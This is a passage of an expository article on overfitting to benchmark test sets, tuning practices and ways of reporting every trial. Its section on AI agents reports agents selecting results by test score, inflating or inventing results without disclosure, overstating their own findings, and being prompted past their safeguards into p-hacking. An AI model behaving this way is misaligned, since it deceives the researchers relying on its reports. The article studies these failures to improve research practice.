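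In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran the random-label attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 public labels. Ordinary scoring strongly inflated the attacker's result, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the best of k random guesses would produce. They also rescored a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Among the top ten on the final ranking, only sixth and eighth place swapped. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence only that the Ladder does little harm.

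Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder mechanism. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that enters many private variants of a model, as some did on Chatbot Arena, has much the same advantage as a participant with many accounts.

There is little sign that anyone uses the Ladder or the reusable holdout. Blum and Hardt ended by saying that it would be interesting to try the Ladder in a real competition. Their code has 16 stars on its Julia Packages listing, *A reliable leaderboard algorithm for machine learning competitions* (2015), which is very few for a tool that people rely on. The obstacle is that both mechanisms need somebody to withhold the labels. Anyone can download the CIFAR-10 test labels, so a researcher tuning on her own would have to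 hide them from herself. Cost and difficulty are not obstacles, and Hardt points out that a researcher can use the reusable holdout without understanding differential privacy.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

If years of reuse had badly distorted a benchmark, published models should do worse on fresh data, and the newest should lose the most accuracy, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in 2018 and 2019 by collecting new test images for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

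Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, according to the summary by Fregonara and colleagues. But the models kept their order, and a model's old score predicted its new one along a nearly straight line. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to a shift in the data, with the new images differing slightly from the old ones despite the matching procedure. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania and colleagues, 2019) notes that newer models also did better on the new test set, although they had had more time to adapt to the old one. It also cites Yadav and Bottou, who built a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and saw no overfitting on it.

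An 11-point drop is still serious for anyone who wants to know how well a model recognises photographs. But it is a different problem from test-set reuse, and a researcher who had never tuned anything would also have encountered it.

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner comparison, because the public and final scores come from the same pool of data. Participants submit repeatedly against the public part, and Kaggle uses the other part only once, for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

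Kaggle's rules may explain some of this. Participants who fit the public labels too closely lose places in the final ranking, so they have a reason to be careful. Researchers usually face no such ranking when they publish a paper. Overfitting still happens on Kaggle, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous forum posts by participants who complained that their public scores were higher than their final ones.

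### Why the damage was small

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be imitating the Ladder without knowing it. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether her latest model is well above the previous best learns as little from it as a Ladder participant does. This describes a research community that cares mostly about record scores better than it describes hand-tuning, because a hand-tuner also learns from small differences and failed trials.

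Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that most models make similar mistakes. They found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such similarity reduces overfitting.

When a researcher compares two models on the same images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the measured gap in accuracy. Suppose two models are each 93% accurate on 10,000 images. If their errors were independent, they would differ on about 1,300 images, and the standard error of the gap would be 0.36 points. If their errors correlate at 0.75, as in the earlier table of inflation, they differ on about 330 images and the standard error falls to 0.18 points, so chance is less likely to change their ranking. Testing a thousand similar models also carries much less risk of overfitting the held-out data than testing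 a thousand unrelated ones, because many of the similar models are nearly identical.

The two explanations support each other, but both depend on how a community behaves. A leaderboard of unrelated methods, or a team that pursues every gain of a tenth of a point, would have less protection against overfitting to the held-out data.

### Test-tuning as common practice

These studies concern researchers who reuse a test set gradually, by reading each other's papers. Many researchers also tune directly on the data they test on. Fregonara and colleagues list widely used benchmarks where this happens, including ImageNet and GLUE. The organisers of both withhold the official test labels, so researchers report scores on the validation data instead, and often tune on the same data.

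The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library, scores the network on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best-scoring version. The published code for three well-known image models (DeiT, BEiT and MAE) prints the validation score under the name "test". The developers of the language model BERT searched exhaustively for the settings that did best on GLUE's validation data. On the smaller tasks they also trained from several random seeds and kept the best model. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that high computing costs lead researchers to reuse validation data this way, on the assumption that a comparison stays fair if everybody does it.

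### A test of that assumption

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to find out whether the assumption is right. They used five benchmarks with eight networks each: CIFAR-10, a simplified synthetic relative of MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each network they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

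1. They drew a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. They drew 30 random configurations and trained a model with each.
3. They scored all 30 models on both the validation set and the test set.
4. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

Both winners come from the same 30 models, so the only difference is which data was used to choose them. The gain from tuning on the test set cannot be negative, because the second winner is chosen for having the highest test score. The last two columns of the table show how many of the eight networks overtook another in the average scores.

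| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Gain from test-tuning, in points | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Overtook when only they test-tuned | Overtook when all test-tuned |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 1 | 0 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 4 | 1 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 5 | 1 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 3 | 0 |
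| RTE | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 5 | 0 |

Test-tuning helped in all 40 combinations of network and benchmark, and three trials were enough to give it a detectable advantage on every benchmark except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the two rules picked equally good models in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same model.

The comparison is unfair if only one side tunes on the test set. Of the 40 networks, 18 overtook a rival this way, including the runners-up on three of the five benchmarks, which would have taken first place. On RTE, for example, the language model DeBERTa trailed RoBERTa by 73.1% to 73.6%, but tuning on the test set raised its score to 74.7%.

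When all eight networks were tuned on the test set, a network overtook another in only 2 of 40 cases, based on averages over 30 runs. In both cases the overtaken network had led by at most 0.3 points, and the differences between runs were several times larger. Within a single run, tuning all the networks on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks, depending on the benchmark. The order of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differed between two runs without test-set tuning.

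Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 cases. This comparison slightly understates the harm of test-tuning. Averaging several runs shrinks chance variation, which can favour either side, but it does not remove the effect of test-tuning, which always favours whoever does it. Part of the variation also comes from drawing a new split for each run, which does not happen when everyone uses the same official test set.

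The gain from tuning on the test set reflects luck rather than better models. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 replacement images from Recht and colleagues, the test-tuned and validation-tuned models scored the same within the variation between runs. When Fregonara and colleagues chose configurations by their scores on those 2,000 images, they gained about 0.4 points, more than twice the largest gain in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

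They also say that the main limit of their study is that random search is a weak test. It ignores earlier scores, so it belongs to the mild √(ln k / n) case and cannot show what happens in the √(k / n) case. A rerun of one network with 100 trials and larger data splits gave similar results, but it also used random search. They say that Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could overfit more. This warning is worth taking seriously because Schröder and colleagues found that Bayesian searches drift towards configurations that suit one particular validation set, and because almost half the conference authors who tuned their models did so by hand.

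Fregonara and colleagues do not recommend test-tuning, but they want researchers who do it to say so, so that new methods can be compared fairly. This is sensible if papers also report the number of trials. The study gave every network the same number, but a team that runs 500 test-tuned trials still has an advantage over one that runs 30.

### Drug-property leaderboards

The evidence is less reassuring in drug research. Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) runs 22 public leaderboards for predicting how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to a drug. Anyone can download the test compounds with their answers. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the rankings. Several of these researchers work at Receptor.AI, which builds such models.

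They built a model for each leaderboard with a two-stage search, using only the training compounds. The first stage added groups of chemical features one at a time and kept those that helped, and the second tuned the hyperparameters by Bayesian optimisation. Then they repeated both stages with the test compounds in place of the training compounds. Both stages use earlier results to choose the next step, so this search is closer to hand-tuning than random search is.

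Models not tuned on the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. Test-tuned models did so on 10, and ranked first on five of them. On the liver damage leaderboard, test-tuning raised the model from 16th to 2nd. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a harmful compound above a harmless one, rose from 0.86 to 0.94. On the bioavailability leaderboard, the model stayed in 21st place. The individual ranks are approximate, because the paper's text and summary table give different values for several of them, and in one row of the table a lower score has a better rank.

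Koleiev and colleagues also found the problem in real entries. One developer had submitted two models whose tuning code randomly re-split the full dataset, which put some test compounds in the validation set. After they corrected the split, one model fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. This looks like a programming mistake rather than a deliberate trick.

Tuning on the test set does not explain the whole leaderboard. MapLight, a model that uses the same features for every task, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 tasks, more often than the deliberately overfitted models. Koleiev and colleagues reran it and got nearly the same scores on most tasks.

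These results agree with those of Fregonara and colleagues more than they seem to. The overfitted models were compared with entries that, as far as anyone knows, were mostly not tuned on the test set. This is the same one-sided comparison in which 18 of 40 networks overtook a rival. Nobody has rerun the TDC leaderboards with every entry tuned on the test set.

### When a small test set changes the verdict

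Test-tuning changes a ranking when the gain is larger than the gap to the next competitor. This was true for five of the seven networks that had a rival above them on RTE, and for one on CIFAR-10. The gain depends mostly on the number of test examples, and the gap depends on how crowded the leaderboard is.

The drug data show both effects. The liver dataset has fewer than 500 compounds, and TDC sets aside a fifth of them for testing. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.86 is therefore about 0.04, so a gain of 0.08 is roughly two standard errors, which a search over many configurations can easily produce by luck. Three datasets on how drugs inhibit liver enzymes have more than 12,000 compounds each, and there the test-tuned models scored about the same as models tuned without the test set. But on Ames, a dataset of about 7,000 compounds tested for whether they cause mutations, test-tuning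 still lifted the model from 10th place to first on the leaderboard with a gain of a few points of AUROC. Koleiev and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Kamuntavičius and colleagues, which found that many gaps between the top TDC entries are too small to tell the entries apart statistically.

Re-splitting the same data helps only partly. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) compares eleven methods on all 22 datasets and repeats each comparison with ten different splits of the compounds. It warns that the splits reuse the same compounds, so they measure how much the results depend on the split but not how well the methods would do on new compounds.

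A researcher can estimate in advance whether her test set is large enough. Suppose she wants a lead of half a percentage point to equal two standard errors, and the two models' errors correlate at 0.75. If both models are about 93% accurate, she needs roughly 5,200 test examples. If they are about 70% accurate, as on RTE, she needs nearly 17,000. BERT's and RoBERTa's developers chose their models on the official RTE validation set, which has 277 examples.

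## When AI agents do the tuning

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write and run code and read the results. Researchers now give such agents the tuning that the student did by hand. The agent proposes a configuration, trains a model, checks the validation score and decides what to try next.

### How an agent searches

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied two leading agents, AIDE and ML-Master, in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*. Both build a tree of programs that train models. At every step the agent drafts a new program, repairs one that crashed or improves one that works. It then runs that program and uses the validation score to choose which program to change next. In AIDE, an improvement is a single change to a working program, so the search closely resembles grad student descent.

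Agents can run trials quickly. In an experiment on survey data, described below, one agent fitted 100 statistical models in about 15 minutes for $1.68. Training neural networks takes far longer, but an agent can do it overnight and at weekends. In the earlier best-of-n calculation, 100 trials inflated the best score twice as much as six trials did.

Whether anyone can count the trials afterwards depends on the software. AIDE keeps a journal of its search, and Au and colleagues used these journals to find that 46% of the bugs it ran into were repeats, because the branches of its search tree share no memory of failures. A person who tunes through a chat assistant usually has no journal. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls the result "invisible forking". A new analysis takes seconds instead of hours, the assistant does not mention earlier attempts, and the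 conversation makes each attempt feel like a refinement of the last. Ashton's paper is about economics and does not test this argument experimentally.

Au and colleagues found that agents often stopped after a few working programs and skipped hyperparameter tuning, even with plenty of computing time left. Telling the agent AIDE to tune raised its average score on seven of nine prediction tasks, but most of the largest gains seem to come from runs that no longer failed. On the task with the biggest gain, four of the ten original runs produced no valid answer, and the other six already averaged 0.969. Counting the failures as zero gives an average of 0.58, and the reported gain of 0.39 brings it back to 0.97. The experiment therefore shows little about how much performance the agents lost by skipping tuning.

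### Validation and test scores

MLE-bench is a set of Kaggle competitions in which agents earn medals according to where they would have placed among the human entrants. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on improving such agents, cites a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

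No real entrant can choose this way, so the figure is an upper limit on what better selection could gain. Some of it is luck on the test data, which no honest method could capture. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming the scores they report for themselves and using the same validation data both to steer the search and to pick the final entry.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) compared validation scores with scores on a holdout set that their AI agents never saw. The agents ran on Claude Opus and worked on eight tasks, including census records, image recognition and language modelling. They overfitted little under the standard instruction, "Try a range of approaches. Let the metric decide." Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, which limits how much luck can raise validation scores.

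The researchers then gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The researchers changed the access and the instruction together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

### Choosing by the test score

Some systems let the agent see test scores while it is still choosing. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from the idea to a finished paper. Each has a component that judges candidate experiments and picks one to build on or report. To find out whether test scores influence that choice, Luo and colleagues did the following:

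1. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen it in training.
2. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data.
3. They made a copy of each set in which they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate now had the worst test score. They left the training and validation scores alone.
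4. They had the system choose from each version ten times, which gave 200 choices per version.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, real test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
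| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both versions of the experiment. The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time, so test-tuning is built into the software. The experiment does not show how much this inflates published scores, because validation and test results rarely conflict this much among real candidates. Both systems also ran on models that are now old.

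Neither system trained on the test data. Luo and colleagues checked this by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels, which should have limited test accuracy to about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 still reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had tested its models on part of the data or on new data it had made up, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

Newer agents also produce unreliable reports. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that agents' write-ups of their own research overstated the results.

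### Steering an analysis

A clean test set can expose an inflated accuracy score. Researchers who estimate an effect from survey data usually have no such check, so selection by agents is more dangerous in that work.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three questions, one of which was whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. They used four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. An AI auditor read the transcript of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

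The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the p-hacking instructions than under the sceptical ones, depending on the question. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with p-hacking instructions and 21% of those with sceptical ones, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the runs that passed.

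Asher, Malzahn and colleagues examined the same problem in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026). According to Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, both studies found that explicit prompting can bypass an agent's safeguards and make it inflate its estimates, while neutral or merely directional wording has modest effects.

Miao and colleagues found that giving an agent a belief can be enough to produce hidden selection. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It ran ten rounds of ten statistical models, could see all earlier results, and then reported one of the 100 models. There were 20 agents for each belief.

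On the immigration question, the average estimates of the two camps of agents differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human research teams with opposing views working on the same data. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008, two-fifths of the original gap.

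Because the software logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see how the gap arose. In the first round the two camps got nearly identical results. The gap widened as the agents used earlier results to choose what to try next, and again when each agent picked its final report. Schröder and colleagues separated these same two effects, adaptation and selection, in automatic tuning.

In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its belief, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. A researcher who looks for bugs only when her new method loses to the baseline makes the same mistake.

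An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and 31 reports in a sample of 40 got a pass from most of the human reviewers. The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, so they could not tell that the agent had chosen the analysis from 100. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with one another about which analyses were sound.

### The Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose an m-value (m for "multiverse"), which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, where a p-value does the opposite. They estimate it with a procedure that they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

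1. A language model writes researcher personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Each persona runs as 20 independent agents, and each agent tries 100 analyses. The software logs all of them, about 6,000 in the immigration example.
3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors, which left 4,392.
4. The researcher compares the published result t₀ with the results T of the remaining analyses:

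m = 2 × the smaller of (share of T at or below t₀) and (share of T at or above t₀)

For example, one human analysis found an effect of immigration 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or 66 of them, gave a result that low.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. The agents' analyses cost about $100 in total.

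That conclusion depends on whether agents try the same range of analyses as people. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had AI models repeat an experiment done by 164 human teams and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. If the agents' range is too narrow, ordinary human analyses look extreme and the 13.5% overstates the selection. About a fifth of the human analyses in the immigration study used types of model that the agents never tried. Miao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different company's agent and got nearly the same ranking of m-values (a correlation of 0.93), but both agents may miss the same analyses. An analysis may also be rare because it is more careful than the others.

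The m-value does not apply directly to tuned models, because tuning is meant to find a configuration far better than the typical one. The procedure would be more useful for comparing two methods. Agents could tune both many times, and the researcher could count how often the new one wins, much as Cooper and colleagues did with random search. Miao and colleagues suggest using the Agentic Bootstrap to evaluate AI models, but they have calculated m-values only for the immigration question.

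### Searches that can be logged and rerun

The Delft researchers had to build a web page to record people's trials, but an agent's software can automatically save every program, score and discarded attempt. Anyone with the data can also run the agent again. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that a coding agent can now easily replicate a paper's analysis and then vary the choices in it.

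Reruns can also show when an agent has found nothing. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, make reasonable changes to the agent's input and check whether it can still tell signal from noise. They tested OpenAI's Codex this way on 11 real datasets. In six of them, the evidence did not support a positive conclusion well, although a single run might have reached one. The agent's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

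Researchers can also erase an agent's memory, which they cannot do with a person. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this to test whether a good score came from a good recipe or from fitting the validation data. They had a language model compress the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), which can carry very little information about particular validation examples. A fresh agent then followed the prompt without access to the validation data or the original code.

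The fresh agents largely matched the original scores. One recipe for a language model still worked at 16 tokens but broke down at eight. The original agent's advantage disappeared when it had exploited the validation data. The test flagged every checkpoint produced by exploiting the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

Agents also make the Ladder practical for a researcher working alone, because she can easily hide the validation labels from an agent. In another experiment, Bertran, Roth and Wu told agents only whether each model beat their previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

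This restriction also makes it possible to count the paths the search could have taken. With 50 submissions, the seventh improvement can arrive in about 14 million ways, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other five can fall anywhere between the first and the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples, a bound that covers all these paths guarantees that the score is within 4.7 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. This is too loose to tell whether a half-point lead is real, but it requires no assumptions about how the agent chooses its submissions.

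Logs also help reviewers find flawed projects. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which had results selected by test score. The auditor caught 32% of the flawed projects from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. In both cases, it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, nearly four-fifths of the projects it flagged using the logs and code would be sound, so a person would have to check each one.

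A log of thousands of steps is hard for a person to read, and several research groups are building tools to display such logs. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents software that groups the choices in many agent runs into forks and links each one to the code behind it. The software also flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the write-up. It builds its list of forks from the runs themselves because a fixed list can miss many choices. About a third of the 1,120 choices recovered in the study by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu did not fit the categories prepared for them. Balaji and colleagues have demonstrated the software on one collection of runs, about the red-card question.

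Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether seeing alternative analyses changes what people believe. In a pre-registered study, 48 people gave their opinion on a question before and after seeing an agent's analysis. People who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, tended to move towards that result. When they saw several, they relied less on the extreme result and finished closer to the middle of the range. They rarely thought of alternative analyses on their own. Showing nine paths added little over showing three, but someone still has to choose which three to show. The study concerned data analysis, and nobody has yet shown that such displays help reviewers judge a tuned model.

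Even a complete log may cover only one run. At $1.68 a run, a researcher could start 20 agents and publish the most favourable report with its full, accurate log. Readers could count the 100 analyses behind that report, but they would need to see her computing bill to find out about the 1,900 in the other 19 runs.

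## Reporting every attempt

Researchers who keep the score of every trial can report more than the highest one. The best-known way is to report expected validation performance, the best validation score that a given number of random trials would reach on average. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed that papers plot this value against the number of trials, so that readers can see how much tuning a result takes. The plot needs no extra training runs because it uses the scores from the original search.

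### From a list of scores to a curve

Suppose a researcher trains five random configurations of a model and gets validation accuracies of 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 80%. A reader who can afford only two trials would like to know what to expect from them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Write V for the score of one random trial. The best of n trials is v or less only if all n trials score v or less. If the trials are independent, the probability of this is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.
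2. The best score is exactly v with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ.
3. Multiplying each score by this probability and adding up the results gives the expected best score, Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ).
4. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researcher uses the shares among her own trials. Four of her five scores are 76% or less and three are below 76%, so she takes P(V ≤ 76) to be 4/5 and P(V < 76) to be 3/5.

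With two trials, the best score is therefore 76% with probability (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 28%. By the same calculation, it is 80% with probability 36%, and one of the three lower scores with probability 36%. The expected best score, weighted by these probabilities, is 76.3%. For one trial the formula gives the plain average, 74.4%, and for five trials it gives 78.5%.

The 78.5% is lower than the 80% her own five trials reached because the formula estimates what another researcher should expect from five new trials. It uses the five known scores as a stand-in for all possible ones. Each new trial therefore has a one-in-five chance of scoring 80%, and all five miss it about a third of the time. Lucic and colleagues had estimated the same quantity in their GAN study by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of runs. The formula gives the value that such resampling approaches as the number of draws grows.

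The curve does not remove the luck in validation scores, so readers still need a test score to know how well the chosen model does on new cases.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Card and colleagues first tried the method on sorting sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. They ran 50 random trials of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and 50 of a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network did after that. The best scores after 50 trials were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Two honest researchers, one with time for five trials and one with time for 50, would therefore tend to recommend different classifiers.

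The validation set has 1,101 sentences, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even if the two classifiers' errors correlated at 0.75, the final gap of 0.7 points would be smaller than its standard error of about 1 point. The experiment shows that the ranking on these sentences depends on the budget, but not which classifier is better on new sentences.

The second experiment measured the budget in hours. Language programs often start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that others have computed from large amounts of text to represent words. GloVe gives each word one fixed list. ELMo is a pretrained network that computes a different list for the same word in different sentences. A researcher can freeze ELMo's weights or fine-tune them, which means training them further on her own task. An earlier study by Peters and colleagues found that freezing them worked better.

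| Time available for tuning | Best expected result |
|--|--|
| Less than 2 hours | GloVe |
| About 6 hours to 1 day | ELMo, frozen |
| Much longer, such as 10 days | ELMo, fine-tuned |

The earlier finding was correct for budgets of about a day. Without the curve, readers with budgets of two hours or two weeks would have had no reason to doubt that the finding applied to them.

Card and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards to estimate how many random trials a published score corresponds to. They started with the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. It reported that its new model, DGEM, did better than three older ones. In random search, the simplest baseline needed 2 trials to match its published score, and DGEM needed 20. With a larger budget, all the models did substantially better than the paper had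 reported and the neural ones ended up close together, as one would expect if the baselines had been tuned too little.

The best-known estimate concerns BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. The BiDAF paper did not describe any hyperparameter search, but random search needed 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected score matched the published one. The 18 days are the time for a random search through a space that Card and colleagues chose themselves, not an estimate of how long BiDAF's developers spent tuning. A team with good intuition might have needed far fewer trials. Card and colleagues suspect that the published score came from a combination of intuition and extensive tuning. The estimate is most useful to someone who wants to apply BiDAF to new data and would otherwise plan for only one run.

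Researchers still use such curves. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) plots the expected best score of four training methods for every budget from 1 to 100 trials, averaged over nine tasks. One of the methods, DiLoCo, led for budgets of up to five trials because only 1% of its configurations failed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studies algorithms that learn to choose actions, using a full budget of 200 trials for each algorithm and dataset. On tasks that require continuous control, such as setting the force on a joint, the best scores levelled off before the ranking of the algorithms settled. A team that stops tuning when its scores stop improving may therefore publish an unreliable comparison even if its model is good.

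Even without a curve, the number of trials helps a reader interpret a comparison. If the model with fewer trials wins, tuning it more won't reverse the result. If the model with more trials wins, the cause could be the model, the tuning or both. Card and colleagues give the example of an LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for about 1,500 trials. Comparing it with a new model that had fewer trials is informative only if the new model wins.

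### A dispute about the formula

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that for two or more trials the formula's estimates are too low on average, unless every configuration scores the same. This bias arises because the formula's imaginary pairs can contain the same trial twice. Tang and colleagues proposed averaging only over sets of different trials. The five scores above form ten such pairs. The better score is 80% in four of them, 76% in three, 74% in two and 72% in one, which gives an average of 76.8% instead of 76.3%.

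To find out whether the bias matters, they built simulations from real tuning results for two document classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM that was harder to tune but better in the end. With 25 trials of each, the original formula on average wrongly put the simple network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. They also tested a common way of adding error bars, resampling the scores, on sets of 50 trials. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20 trials. Lucic and colleagues had used intervals of this kind in the GAN study.

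Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), who had proposed the method, accepted the proof but not the conclusion drawn from it. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, they pointed out that an estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one experiment. They compared both formulas with a third, which is even more biased but varies less. The table applies all three to the five scores.

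| Trials | Original formula | Tang and colleagues (unbiased) | Third formula (most biased) |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 80.0% | 77.8% |

In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased formula's estimates varied the most from one search to the next, and the original formula's had the smallest average squared error. Dodge and colleagues then ran 100 random trials of each of two text classifiers, one of which was clearly better. They repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of these trials for each classifier and used each formula to compare the two. The unbiased formula ranked the worse classifier higher more often than either biased formula did.

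Dodge and colleagues set the budget equal to the number of trials drawn. This put the unbiased formula at a disadvantage, because in that case it returns the highest score, as the last row of the table shows. They were in effect comparing the usual practice of reporting the best result with two formulas that use all the scores. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for using all the scores, but weaker evidence that the bias is harmless, because it involved only one pair of classifiers. In the example from Tang and colleagues, the better model was harder to tune, and a formula that gives too little weight to rare high scores will tend to penalise such a model.

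A researcher can avoid most of the problem by running many more trials than the budget she wants to describe. Dodge and colleagues found that the three curves looked roughly the same with 100 trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later provided valid confidence bands that cover the whole curve at once and require no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### Why hand-tuning has no such curve

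All three formulas assume that the trials are independent draws from one distribution, which is true of random search but not of hand-tuning. The student's six validation scores rose from 91.9% on the first trial to 93.4% on the sixth, and she found the sixth configuration by correcting faults that the earlier trials had revealed. The formulas don't use the order of the scores, so applying them assumes that she could just as easily have tried that configuration first. A curve drawn from her scores would therefore make the model look easier to tune than it is.

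Card and colleagues limit their method to independent draws, which excludes both manual search and Bayesian optimisation because each learns from earlier trials. They call manual search the least reproducible search method because different people make different decisions. Almost half of the conference authors who tuned their models did so by hand, so the formula does not apply to much of the unreported tuning.

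A hand-tuner could run a random search around her final settings and publish the resulting curve, which would show other researchers what to expect if they search the same range. But the curve would leave out the earlier trials she used to choose that range.

Researchers could in principle draw a curve for hand-tuning by having many people tune the same model separately and averaging their best scores after one trial, after two trials and so on. Each person's whole search would count as one independent draw, and the curve would show the expected result of hand-tuning for each budget. The experiment at Delft, in which 31 people tuned the same network, came close to this design, but recruiting that many people is impractical for an ordinary paper. Rerunning an AI agent 31 times is more realistic, though the curve would then describe the agent and not the researcher.

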